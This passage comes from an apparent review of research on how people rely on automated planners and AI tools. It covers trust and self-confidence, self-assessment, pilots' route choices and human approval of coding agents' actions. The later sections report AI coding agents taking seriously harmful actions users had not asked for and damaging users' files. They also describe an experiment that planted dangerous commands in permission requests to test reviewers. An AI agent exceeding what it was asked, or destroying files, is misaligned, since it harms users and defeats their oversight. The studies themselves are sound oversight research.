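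### Better ratings, similar missions

Clare and colleagues used ratings of this second kind in their 2012 experiment with the adjustable vehicle scheduler. Thirty students and researchers each used one of three versions, ten per version. In the first, operators could not change the planner's formula. In the second, they chose one of the five quantities at a time as the top priority, and in the third they could prioritize any combination. Each operator ran two 20-minute missions, one with constant rules and one with new rules every five minutes, and gave the 1-to-5 ratings after each mission.

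| | Fixed formula | One priority at a time | Any combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated performance | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Self-rated confidence | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Satisfaction with the plans | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Area searched; targets found, tracked and destroyed | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
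| Accuracy in answering the command centre's questions | Lower | Lower | Highest |
| Accuracy in reclassifying unknown targets | Lowest | Higher | Higher |
| Operators who attacked against the rules | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The operators who could combine priorities may have been right to think they had done better. With ten operators per version, a comparison of two groups can reliably detect only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate improvement in the missions. The p-values for the differences in ratings (between 0.011 and less than 0.001) also slightly overstate the evidence, because the tests treated two ratings by the same operator as independent.

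The ratings may instead reflect something that the four main scores did not measure. Operators who could combine priorities answered more of the command centre's questions correctly than those with the fixed formula, although the difference fell just short of significance (p = 0.057). In the mission with changing rules, they also replied faster to both timed questions. Clare and colleagues take this as a sign of better awareness of the situation and some spare mental capacity. An operator who understands what is going on and doesn't feel rushed has a reason to report that the mission went well, even if the vehicles found no more targets.

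However, people who could set one priority at a time did not rate their performance or confidence significantly higher than the fixed-formula group did, even though they also reclassified unknown targets more accurately. When the changing-rules mission began with an order to search for new targets, they found more in the first five minutes than either of the other groups. But they had to change the formula 28.3 times per mission on average, compared with 12.4 times for people who could combine priorities, and four of the ten complained in writing about being restricted to one. Frustration may have lowered their ratings, or they may have known about the attacks that broke the rules.

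Satisfaction with the plans did not differ between the versions, so the extra confidence seems to have been about the operators themselves, or their command of the planner, more than about the schedules. Even then, one person who could combine priorities wrote, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things." The most likely explanation is that control and ease of use raised the ratings, perhaps helped by better awareness. Comparing individuals would be a better test than comparing groups. If awareness raised the ratings, the operators with the highest ratings within each version should also have answered the most questions correctly.

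The earlier six-person experiment by Forest and colleagues produced a similar mismatch. Participants spent up to 15 minutes planning each mission for several unmanned aircraft before take-off, and some interfaces let them change the weights on five factors. Clare and colleagues report that participants rated the interface with the most control highest, found adjusting the weights more intuitive and trusted the resulting plans more. They also report that the best-scoring plans came from an interface without adjustable weights.

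The adjustable interface may well have given the participants plans closer to their own goals, but that would be of little use to a commander who wanted the most valuable targets in the least time. With six participants, the experiment can't show much more than that people can prefer an interface without scoring high with it. Confidence can also fall without any detectable loss of performance, as it did when Clare showed operators a demanding reference line.

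### Trust minus self-confidence

In experiments published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray developed an account of why people who trust automation equally may use it differently. People compare their trust in the automation, $T$, with their confidence in doing the task themselves, $C$. They tend to use the automation when

$$T - C > 0$$

and to work by hand when the difference is negative.

Suppose two drivers both trust a route planner at 60 out of 100, but one rates her own route planning at 80 and the other rates his at 40. Trust minus self-confidence is −20 for her and +20 for him, so we would expect her to plan her own route and him to follow the planner. Their trust ratings alone would predict the same behaviour from both, which may be one reason such ratings predict reliance so poorly across people.

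Later experiments support the importance of self-confidence but not necessarily the exact formula. *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) summarises several of them. In a 2000 study by Lewandowsky and colleagues, self-confidence determined whether people kept control. De Vries and colleagues found in 2003 that people were biased towards trusting their own abilities over the automation. If so, people may hand over control only when their trust in the automation clearly exceeds their self-confidence, rather than as soon as the two are equal.

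The formula also gives equal weight to trust and self-confidence. A correlation between $T - C$ and use does not prove that this weighting is right, because it could appear even if people considered only their self-confidence ($C$). A stricter test would check whether trust still predicts use among people with the same self-confidence.

Following the rule does not guarantee a good decision either. Patton describes a 1995 study by Riley in which people's self-confidence influenced their use of automation but did not accurately reflect their competence. In that study, people's accuracy without the automation did not correlate with how much they used it. Suppose an automated planner produces sound plans 80% of the time, and an operator working alone does so 60% of the time but believes her rate is 90%. By Lee and Moray's rule, she will plan by hand and produce 20 fewer sound plans per hundred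 than the planner would.

Self-confidence may also depend on which method people try first. Patton cites a study by Moray and colleagues in which operators felt more confident in themselves if they did the task by hand before using the automation. That should lower $T - C$ for people who start by hand. But Patton also reports that de Vries and colleagues found a lower $T - C$ among people who started with the automation. The two results conflict unless the order changed trust as well, so they don't clearly show whether an employer should have people start by hand or with the planner.

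The role of workload is even less settled. In the few older studies where people could switch automation on and off, task difficulty did not seem to affect how much they used it. Patton's three experiments looked at this more closely.

In the first experiment, set in the simulated warehouse, a heavier workload did not change how much people used the automation. It did not change their self-confidence either, so Lee and Moray's account would also predict no change in use. The second experiment had four levels of difficulty, and use of the automation differed between the easiest and the hardest. Patton measured trust and self-confidence only at the end, so we can't tell from this experiment whether self-confidence had fallen as the task got harder. The third compared how hard the task was with how hard people thought it was. Perceived workload influenced use, and so did changes in $T - C$.

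It makes sense that workload has a separate effect. Lee and Moray's rule implies that the hurried operator should have built her own schedule, but she didn't have time. The rule compares how well two methods work but leaves out the time and effort each takes. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley also named trust, mental workload and risk as influences on the use of automation, and warned that use is hard to predict because influences interact and people differ greatly.

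People also use AI for tasks that they could easily do themselves. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) describes an experiment whose tasks included adding 27 and 56 and naming the colour that black and white make when mixed. People said they would use AI for 20% of the easy tasks, but the actual rate was 38%. Over all tasks, the figures were 33% and 47%. There was no evidence that using AI saved time or effort. Few adults doubt that they can add two numbers, so comparing their trust in AI with their self-confidence doesn't explain this use well. Habit or having the AI on the screen might explain it better. The gap between the two rates also suggests that operators' predictions of how often they would rely on a planner are a poor measure of how often they do.

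Papantonis and Belle studied self-confidence when the AI only gives advice, as most planners do. They say researchers had largely neglected this case. They asked 112 people to predict from eight facts, such as occupation and education, whether someone earned more than $100,000 a year, and to state their confidence in each prediction. They chose the cases so that people would tend to feel sure about only half of them. The AI was right on 75% of the cases, compared with about 66% for people in a pilot test.

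People's self-confidence significantly influenced their accuracy with the AI's help, their reliance and their trust. Self-confidence here varied from case to case, which is closer to what an operator needs than one overall rating. A van driver may be sure about the street with the market but unsure about a suburb she has never visited, and a single question about her ability to plan routes would miss that difference.

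### Estimating one's own score

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) measured all three kinds of confidence in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*. They gave 246 people 20 logic problems from an American law-school admission test and required them to consult ChatGPT (running GPT-4o, since superseded) at least once per problem. After each answer, participants rated their confidence on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". At the end, they estimated how many problems they had solved and how many they would have solved without AI.

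A second study repeated this with 245 people and added a group of 207 who worked without AI. Fernandes and colleagues told both groups they would earn a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

| | Study 1, with AI | Study 2, with AI | Study 2, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 12.98 | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Participants' estimate | 16.50 | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Overestimate | 3.52 | 3.82 | 3.91 |
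| Mean confidence in right answers (0–100) | 82.5 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Mean confidence in wrong answers (0–100) | 77.0 | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

In the first study, confidence averaged about 81 over all answers, while 65% of them were right. Participants were therefore overconfident by about 16 points, though this figure is rough because they were not asked to rate their confidence as a probability. Their confidence also distinguished poorly between right and wrong answers. The AUC was 0.62, which means that if you picked one right and one wrong answer by the same person at random, the right one would have the higher confidence only 62% of the time.

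Self-confidence was too high as well. Participants in the first study thought they would have solved 11.6 problems alone. In an earlier study by Jansen and colleagues, 3,543 people who did the same problems without AI averaged 9.45. By their own estimates, AI helped participants solve 4.9 more problems, but the difference between the two samples was about 3.5. This is only a rough check, because the samples were different people tested at different times.

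Fernandes and colleagues conclude that AI improves people's performance but leads them to overestimate it. Their second study doesn't support the claim about overestimation, because people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much. AI raised the average score by 3.6 problems and the average estimate by 3.5. Both groups were also about equally bad at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. In the first study, a statistical model had estimated about twice as much bias with AI as in Jansen's sample, but in the second, the same model showed no clear difference between people with and without AI.

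AI may have changed who overestimates their own performance. Without AI, the weakest participants usually overestimate the most, a pattern known as the Dunning–Kruger effect. In both studies, the statistical model detected this pattern among people without AI but not among people with it. However, a simpler comparison of the same data showed that the lowest scorers with AI still overestimated more than the highest. The pattern was also harder to detect among people with AI because AI had brought most scores into a narrow range.

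In both studies, people who claimed more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (correlations of about 0.2), although their understanding was also self-reported.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) offers a theory of why AI should make self-assessment harder. Without tools, a novice's essay looks like a novice's work, so the writer can learn something about their skill from its quality. With AI, a novice can produce work that looks expert and can no longer judge their skill this way. The same could happen to an operator who sends out tidy schedules all day. The theory is plausible for people's confidence in what they can do without the tool, but the law-test results give little support for extending it to confidence in the finished work, since people's estimates were just as inaccurate without AI.

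Evidence from education bears more directly on skill. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, cited by Fernandes and colleagues, students solved mathematics problems 48% better with ChatGPT but did 17% worse than a control group in exams. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that their performance later declined in an exam without it. Operators who seldom plan by hand may likewise be slow to notice that they are getting worse at it. If they still believe they could step in, $C$ in Lee and Moray's formula will reflect an ability they no longer have.

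### Estimated and measured time saved

Time is useful for testing self-assessment because people can estimate it in the same units researchers use to measure it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided whether they could use AI for it.

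On average, the programmers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%. After the study, they estimated that it had cut the time by 20%. It had actually increased the time by 19%.

Yet the same programmers were fairly good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. Programmers find out how long each job takes but never see the same job done both with and without AI, which may be why experience corrected their judgement of task length and not of AI's effect. Operators of planners likewise see how a mission went but not how it would have gone with the plan they rejected.

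The sample of sixteen people is small, and the slowdown is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. METR (2025) considers the evidence for the gap between estimate and measurement stronger, because even a 2% slowdown is far from the estimated 20% saving. Some programmers said AI made the work easier, so they may have mistaken ease for speed. However, the question was plainly about time, unlike a rating of "performance".

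Newer tools appear to have changed the measured effect. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. Those ten were now an estimated 18% faster with AI (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower), while the 47 new participants were an estimated 4% faster (interval from 15% faster to 9% slower).

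METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they would have to do half of their tasks without AI, and 30 to 50% of those surveyed held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off others.

The first trial therefore can't show whether current AI slows programmers down, but it is still good evidence that skilled people can use a tool for months and be wrong about whether it helps. At the end of that trial, programmers estimated that the tools had saved them 20%, though the tools had made them slower. The ten programmers who returned had a measured saving of 18%, close to that estimate. People's beliefs about a tool can become roughly true because the tool has improved, even if they are no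 better at judging it.

People's assessments of their own performance also depend on what they think they are estimating. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but three questions about how much more valuable their work had become produced median answers of only 1.4 to 2 times. These estimates can both be accurate, because AI makes it quick to do things that were hardly worth doing, such as building an elaborate chart of little use.

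METR had no measured results to compare with these survey answers, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. It examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. Two of them had public work it could check, and METR was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. They knew about the earlier gap between estimates and measurements and may have corrected their answers for it, though METR acknowledges they could have corrected too far.

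## Over-reliance on flawed plans

People who misjudge how much a tool helps them may also miss how it changes their judgement. A driver who sees the planner's route before thinking about her own may check fewer things, or different things, than she would have unaided. If the route is flawed, she can end up with a worse plan than she would have made alone. Some of the clearest evidence that this can happen comes from airline pilots.

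### The flight-planning experiments

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to reroute aircraft that had just taken off and had bad weather ahead. The pilots had flown an average of 9,300 hours in commercial aircraft. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version, and all of them worked through the same four flights in the same order.

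- With sketching only, pilots built a route by clicking navigation points on a map, and the computer worked out fuel, arrival time and the best altitudes.
- With suggestions on request, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- With automatic suggestions, a route that avoided all predicted turbulence and rain appeared at the start. Pilots could still request others or sketch their own.

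All three versions gave access to the same weather data. The planner's weakness was that it treated forecasts as certain, so it did not count a route close to a storm as dangerous if the forecast showed the storm missing it.

This weakness mattered most on a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio. Thunderstorms were scattered across the area, some too tall to fly over. Under the strictest limits, the planner proposed an eastern route between two severe storms. Summer storms in Texas change quickly, and these two could have merged and closed the gap. A western route was better, but the planner proposed it only to pilots who accepted light turbulence and rain.

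The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose a given route.

| Flight and route | Sketching only | Suggestions on request | Automatic suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland to Northbrook: the planner's route, which was sound | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| Oakland to Joliet: the faster route, north of the storm | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| Cheyenne to San Antonio: the poor eastern route | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Albuquerque to New Orleans: the planner's route, slightly faster but closer to the storm's path | 5 | 5 | 7 |

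NASA's longer report on the experiment, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, states that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor route (four pilots instead of one). An exact test on these numbers gives p ≈ 0.30, so the San Antonio flight alone can't establish that automatic suggestions did harm.

The Portland flight provides firmer evidence that suggestions changed how pilots reasoned (p < 0.004). Pilots who sketched their own route had to decide where to go after each navigation point, so they zoomed in on the place where the route could turn south behind the storm. There they saw how close the next leg came to the forecast storm and began to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Six of the ten chose a route farther from the storm. Pilots who were given a suggested route usually viewed all of it on a national map, compared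 time and fuel, and accepted it.

Every route that pilots chose on the Portland flight was reasonable, so the suggestion did no harm there. But pilots who reasoned the same way on the San Antonio flight would have overlooked the main danger. Layton and colleagues had expected automatic suggestions to make pilots think less about uncertainty, but they had not foreseen this effect on the Portland flight.

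The pilots who accepted the eastern route to San Antonio gave it some thought first. Nine of the ten with automatic suggestions worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of those who could only sketch. Several produced the western route but rejected it and accepted the planner's proposal after seeing moderate turbulence at some altitudes near the end. Predicted turbulence was a poor test because the planner had chosen the eastern route to avoid it. One of these pilots said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

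Pilots also chose poor routes without automated help. One pilot who could only sketch routes chose the poor eastern one himself, picking one point at a time and never comparing east with west. Another flew all the way around the storms to the east, which took 24% more fuel than the western route. On the Joliet flight, four sketch-only pilots went south of the storm, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three sketch-only pilots had not looked at the winds.

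### When the suggestion appears

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added data from 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. They concluded that a suggestion shown early in a person's work on a problem can influence how the person sees the situation and evaluates alternatives. The question has become more practical now that some dispatchers have AI software that searches weather and congestion data faster than a person can, as Kwon describes in the magazine *Aerospace America*.

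The timing of a suggestion could matter because the first thing people see affects what they look for next. A pilot who has studied the storms has some idea of what a good route must avoid. One pilot with automatic suggestions began the San Antonio flight by checking whether the proposed route improved on the original, before he had looked at the weather. Almost any detour would have been an improvement.

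However, the experiment with pilots doesn't isolate the effect of timing. Pilots who could request suggestions sometimes did so after only a brief look at the weather, and the limits they set affected which route they got. They also accepted the poor route almost as often as pilots who saw it automatically (three compared with four). A cleaner test would show everyone the same flawed proposal, some before they had planned for themselves and some afterwards.

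Hayes, Larson and Ravinder came close to this in *Weasel*, a study with 18 members of the US armed forces. Their planner, also called Weasel, listed ways an enemy might position its units. In one of three scenarios, it left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Depending on the scenario, participants saw Weasel's list before making their own, made their own and then chose between the two, or made their own and then revised it after seeing Weasel's.

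Five participants, three of them experts, repeated Weasel's omission, whereas only one made it when working by hand. Four of the five had made their own plans before seeing the list. If the design was balanced, that is four of the twelve who planned first and one of the six who saw the list first. The sample is too small to show that planning first makes people more likely to repeat the omission, but there is no sign that it helps. The average quality of participants' lists did not fall in this scenario, perhaps because adding to an incomplete list is easier than repairing a dangerous route.

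### Four explanations and how to tell them apart

Researchers use several terms for the errors that lead an operator to accept a flawed plan. Complacency means monitoring automation too little because it usually works. Automation bias means relying on its advice instead of looking at the evidence. Anchoring means adjusting too little from the first plan one sees. The operator may also be making a sensible choice to save effort, because flaws are rare and checking takes time.

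All four can produce the same log entry, an accepted plan that contains a flaw. Telling them apart requires a change in the operator's situation.

| Explanation | What the operator does | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Complacency | Does not look, or looks too late | Checking falls after many sound plans or during other work, and does not recover when the operator learns that flaws have become common |
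| Automation bias | Looks at the advice in place of other evidence, or discounts evidence against it | People open more weather data when they see the same route without a recommendation |
| Anchoring | Examines the evidence and edits the plan, but too little | Final plans depend on which plan people saw first, even if they know someone picked it at random |
| Sensible saving of effort | Checks when it seems worth the time | Checking rises promptly when people learn that flaws are more common or more costly |

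Complacency is especially hard to tell apart from sensibly saving effort, because in both cases operators check less after a long run of good plans. The difference should appear when an operator knows that conditions have changed, because one who was saving effort will start checking again.

Complacency explains the San Antonio flight poorly. All ten pilots with automatic suggestions opened the storm radar, as did everyone in the other groups, and most explored alternatives. They weren't saving effort either. Anchoring is a better explanation, although these pilots did not stay near the proposal and make small edits. They moved to a quite different route and then returned to the proposal, so it served more as a fallback. Layton and colleagues call overreliance and overtrust "rather shallow labels" because a designer can't learn from them which part of the process went wrong.

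### When it pays not to check

Accepting a plan without checking it is often treated as an error in itself. Whether it is one depends on what a check costs and what it would save. Let $p$ be the probability that a plan is flawed, $d$ the probability that a check finds and fixes the flaw, $L$ the loss this avoids and $k$ the cost of the check. On average, checking pays if

$$p\,d\,L > k.$$

The table applies this to invented figures. The nine-minute loss is the one that the street market causes on a Thursday.

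| Situation | $p$ | $d$ | $L$ (minutes) | Average saving (minutes) | Cost of check (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary delivery round | 5% | 60% | 9 | 0.27 | 2 |
| A Thursday round, with a driver who knows about the market | 100% | 100% | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| A survey flight that takes ten hours to repeat if it fails | 5% | 60% | 600 | 18 | 2 |

Over 100 ordinary rounds, a driver who never checks loses 45 minutes to flawed routes. A driver who always checks loses 18 minutes to flawed routes but spends another 200 on checking. The driver who never checks loses less time overall, despite having an over-reliance rate of 100% compared with the other driver's 40%. So accepting a plan without checking it is not always an error, even when the plan turns out to be flawed.

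Besides taking time, checking can do harm if operators spoil good plans, as some of those who edited plans in He and colleagues' study did. If checking leads the operator to damage a share $f$ of sound plans, losing $M$ each time, the saving has to exceed $k + (1-p)fM$ for checking to be worthwhile.

But the formula is less reassuring for operators of brittle planners, because the flaws of these planners tend to cluster. An average flaw rate of 5% can include a Thursday on which every route is wrong. The right policy is then to check on Thursdays, but an operator who never checks may never find out that Thursdays are different. The person who saves effort by not checking may also not be the one who bears the loss. For example, a dispatcher saves two minutes by skipping a check, but if the route is flawed, it is the passengers who fly through a storm.

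### Whether a human in the loop makes a brittle planner safe

According to Smith and colleagues, the typical "safety valve" for brittle systems is to keep a person "in the loop" who makes the final decision.

1. A brittle planner will sometimes propose flawed plans.
2. The operator knows, or can find out, what the planner has left out.
3. The operator will use this knowledge to judge the proposal.
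4. An operator who finds a flaw can produce a better plan in time.
5. Operators will not do as much damage by changing sound plans.

It is supposed to follow that the planner is safe as long as an operator has to approve its plans.

The flight-planning experiment casts the most doubt on the idea that operators will use what they know. Experienced pilots know that forecasts can be wrong, and those who sketched their own route to Northbrook took this into account. Most of those who were given the planner's suggestion had the same data but showed no sign of considering forecast error. The operator's judgement is therefore not an independent check, because the planner's proposal can weaken the judgement meant to correct it.

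Operators may also lack the knowledge to find a flaw. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of mishaps in which AI agents damaged people's files, points out that requests for approval show a command but not its effects. A short command that runs an installation script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run. Finding a flaw is also not enough if a good alternative is hard to produce. Two of the pilots who could only sketch routes each made six attempts before settling on a route to San Antonio.

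One response is to make operators do more of the planning so that they stay involved. Layton and colleagues consider the extreme form of this argument a straw man, since people make errors too. One participant who sketched his own route also chose the poor eastern one.

The best defence of keeping a human in the loop is that it works better than leaving the planner alone, not that it is safe. Without an operator, the planner with its strictest limits would have sent every flight to San Antonio along the eastern route. Six of the ten pilots who saw that proposal at the start rejected it. This is a strong argument for having an operator, at least when the planner is wrong. It does not show that an operator is better off with the planner's suggestion than without it, because nine of the ten sketchers, who worked without one, avoided the eastern route.

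Which design is better overall depends on how often the planner fails and how badly. Suppose that a share $b$ of flights are like the one to San Antonio and the rest are like the one to Joliet. Let $R$ be the cost of the poor eastern route and $E$ the cost of the slower route to Joliet. Taking the pilots' choices at face value, automatic suggestions prevent the slower route on 40% of ordinary flights and add the poor route on 30% of the difficult ones. They are better than sketching if

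$$0.4\,(1-b)\,E > 0.3\,b\,R.$$

If one flight in a hundred is difficult, automatic suggestions are the better design unless the poor route is more than 132 times as bad as the slower one. The slower route adds eight minutes and uses some extra fuel. Most flights between two storms would presumably end safely, but a single accident would outweigh a great many delays. With ten pilots per group, the percentages are rough, so the calculation is more useful for showing what an airline would need to know than for choosing a design.

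### Approvals of agents' plans and actions in logs of real use

Operators who work with AI coding agents now approve hundreds of plans and actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can present a plan before it starts, and in some settings it asks permission before it runs individual commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of plans.

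Many people may click through requests by reflex, as Anthropic infers from the 97% approval rate, but careful reviewers could also approve that many. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The contrast with plans is more informative, since it shows that users don't approve everything the agent proposes. However, people may reject a plan because they have changed their minds or want something else, so we can't tell from the 39% how many flaws they caught.

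The 97% figure covers only the requests that people see, and many actions never reach a person. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making an automated check the default in place of manual approval, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. It also reported that, among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, so the difference may not be due to how well people reviewed.

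Experience seems to change how people supervise as well as how much. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often but also interrupted it more often. These users may have moved from approving each step to watching the work as a whole, so counting approvals alone could understate how much attention they pay. Watching the whole can catch an agent that is heading in the wrong direction, but it is less useful against a command that deletes a folder instantly.

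*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people across 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. Each person had reviewed at least ten such changes during a seven-month period in 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share in which the reviewer demanded changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in the earliest tenth of reviews to 0.79 in the latest.

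Approval of changes written by people fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers did not become more lenient in general. The proposed changes did not get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation under a growing workload. They argue that reviewers who had only learned to trust the agents would approve more changes but inspect them as closely as before.

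That argument is weaker than it looks because reviewers comment mostly when they find something to object to. Better code would therefore produce more approvals and fewer comments even if everyone read it just as carefully. Under the cost formula, it also makes sense to inspect less closely when flaws become rarer. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and that all four of the main agents received updates in 2025. Separating these explanations would require counting the defects in the approved code. Even at the end, reviewers approved only 42% of the time, which is far from automatic approval.

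*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of mishaps and finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 they had approved something without enough information to judge it (a few reports fall into both groups). The reports can be used to study how approval fails, but not how often, because people don't file reports when nothing goes wrong.

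### What developers say about their own reviewing

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers who use coding agents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. 64% said they often did so for at least one type, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Developers who review code carefully evidently don't always review the agent's actions as carefully, and some of those actions leave no trace in the code.

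Some of the answers fit the idea that people save effort where mistakes matter less. Developers were least likely to approve requests without close review when the requests were to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%), and most likely when they were for access to the internet and outside services (36%). But contrary to this idea, developers who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm were more likely than other developers to report approving requests without close review, for six of the seven types of request. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were also more likely to approve something without close review (70% against 43%).

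The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is probably not just that heavy users both hear about more problems and approve more. But some respondents may have chosen high answers throughout, which would make the answers to almost any two questions correlate. Either way, the survey does not support the hope that knowing about the risks is enough to make people check.

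Participants interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar requests and skipping review when they were rushed. A long record of approvals may therefore reflect habit or fatigue more than growing trust.

### An experiment with planted commands

Logs rarely record which actions were dangerous, so it is easier to use an experiment to study whether people catch errors. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for Anthropic, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

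Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests. This looks like complacency or fatigue developing within a few hours, though the testers who got that far may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Placing the dangerous command at a random point in sessions of equal length would rule out the second explanation.

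The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so the 13.6% probably understates how often people would catch a command that threatened their own work. It is hard to say by how much, because the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

In the cost formula, the value of checking depends on how well people check. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and that reading a request takes five seconds. If reading catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands, it is worthwhile only when the damage from one would amount to more than about 100 hours of work. If it catches 90%, the threshold falls to about 15 hours. People who check poorly therefore have a reason to check even less. Someone who has stopped reading requests may be right to approve nearly all of them and still approve one that wipes a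 database.

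## Showing operators the planner's reasoning

Operators who must approve a command or route without seeing the reasons for it have little to judge it by. One remedy is to show them why the planner selected it and the predicted outcome. Human factors researchers call this "transparency" and hope it will calibrate operators' trust, but it may help only if it makes flaws in a plan easier to see.

### Three levels of information

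Researchers often decide what a planner should display by using a model that Chen, Procci and colleagues developed for the US Army in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014). It draws on Endsley's (1995) theory of situation awareness, in which people who are aware of a situation perceive its elements, understand what they mean together and can predict what will happen next. The model has three matching levels of information about the planner: what it is doing, why, and what it predicts will happen, including how uncertain that prediction is.

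The table applies the levels to the van's round, assuming the driver has followed the planner's route on each of the last 20 working days.

| Level | Question | What the driver's screen might show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the planner doing? | Visiting A, B and C in the least driving time, by the round D–A–B–C–D |
| 2 | Why? | Counts driving minutes only: D–A 10, A–B 6, B–C 7, C–D 15. The next-best round takes 41 |
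| 3 | What does it expect, and how sure is it? | 38 minutes. Four of the last 20 rounds took about 50 |

On a Thursday, the driver can learn from level 3 that something sometimes goes wrong, but not that it will go wrong today. The most useful item is "A–B 6" at level 2, because she knows that this trip takes 18 minutes when the market is on. Chen and colleagues write that an operator short of time may need only the proposed action and the expected outcome. But leaving out level 2 would remove the figure that lets this driver see the flaw.

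Level 2 can be shown with graphics instead of text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposed display for several unmanned vehicles in which larger icons mark the vehicles that can arrive soonest and more opaque icons mark those better equipped for the task. An operator can then see at a glance why the planner didn't choose the nearest vehicle.

In the model, transparency helps operators judge how reliable the planner is, which calibrates their trust. They then accept and overrule its plans at the right times, and performance improves. Chen and colleagues stress that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", since people who learn more about an unreliable planner should trust it less. Even so, later studies have often presented higher trust as a benefit.

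### Two plans for unmanned vehicles

IMPACT, a project funded by the US Department of Defense, developed a planner for teams of unmanned vehicles. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) tested the three levels with a simulated version of this planner. For each mission the planner offered plan A, its recommendation, and plan B, its second choice. Plan B was better in three of every eight missions because of information from outside the planner, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intentions.

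Each participant carried out eight missions with each of three displays. The basic display showed the plans. A fuller one added the planner's reasoning, using text and a wheel whose wedges showed how factors such as speed and coverage influenced the recommendation. The fullest also showed uncertainties in the planner's reasoning, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency, gives the results for the two fuller displays and the gain from adding reasoning. The figures for the basic display can be calculated by subtraction.

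| | Basic plan | With reasoning | With reasoning and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted plan A when it was better | About 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Rejected plan A when B was better | About 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Trust in the planner's decisions | Lower than with the fullest display | Not significantly different from either | Higher than with the basic display |
| Workload | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |
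| Response time | No significant difference | No significant difference | No significant difference |

With the basic display, these rates amount to about 5.5 correct choices in eight missions, barely better than the five someone would get by always accepting plan A. Showing the planner's reasoning raises the figure to 6.4, and showing uncertainty as well raises it to 6.9.

Yet people accepted plan A about equally often with every display, in 64, 67 and 63% of missions. They became better at choosing when to accept it, an ability that Guo and colleagues distinguish from the overall level of reliance.

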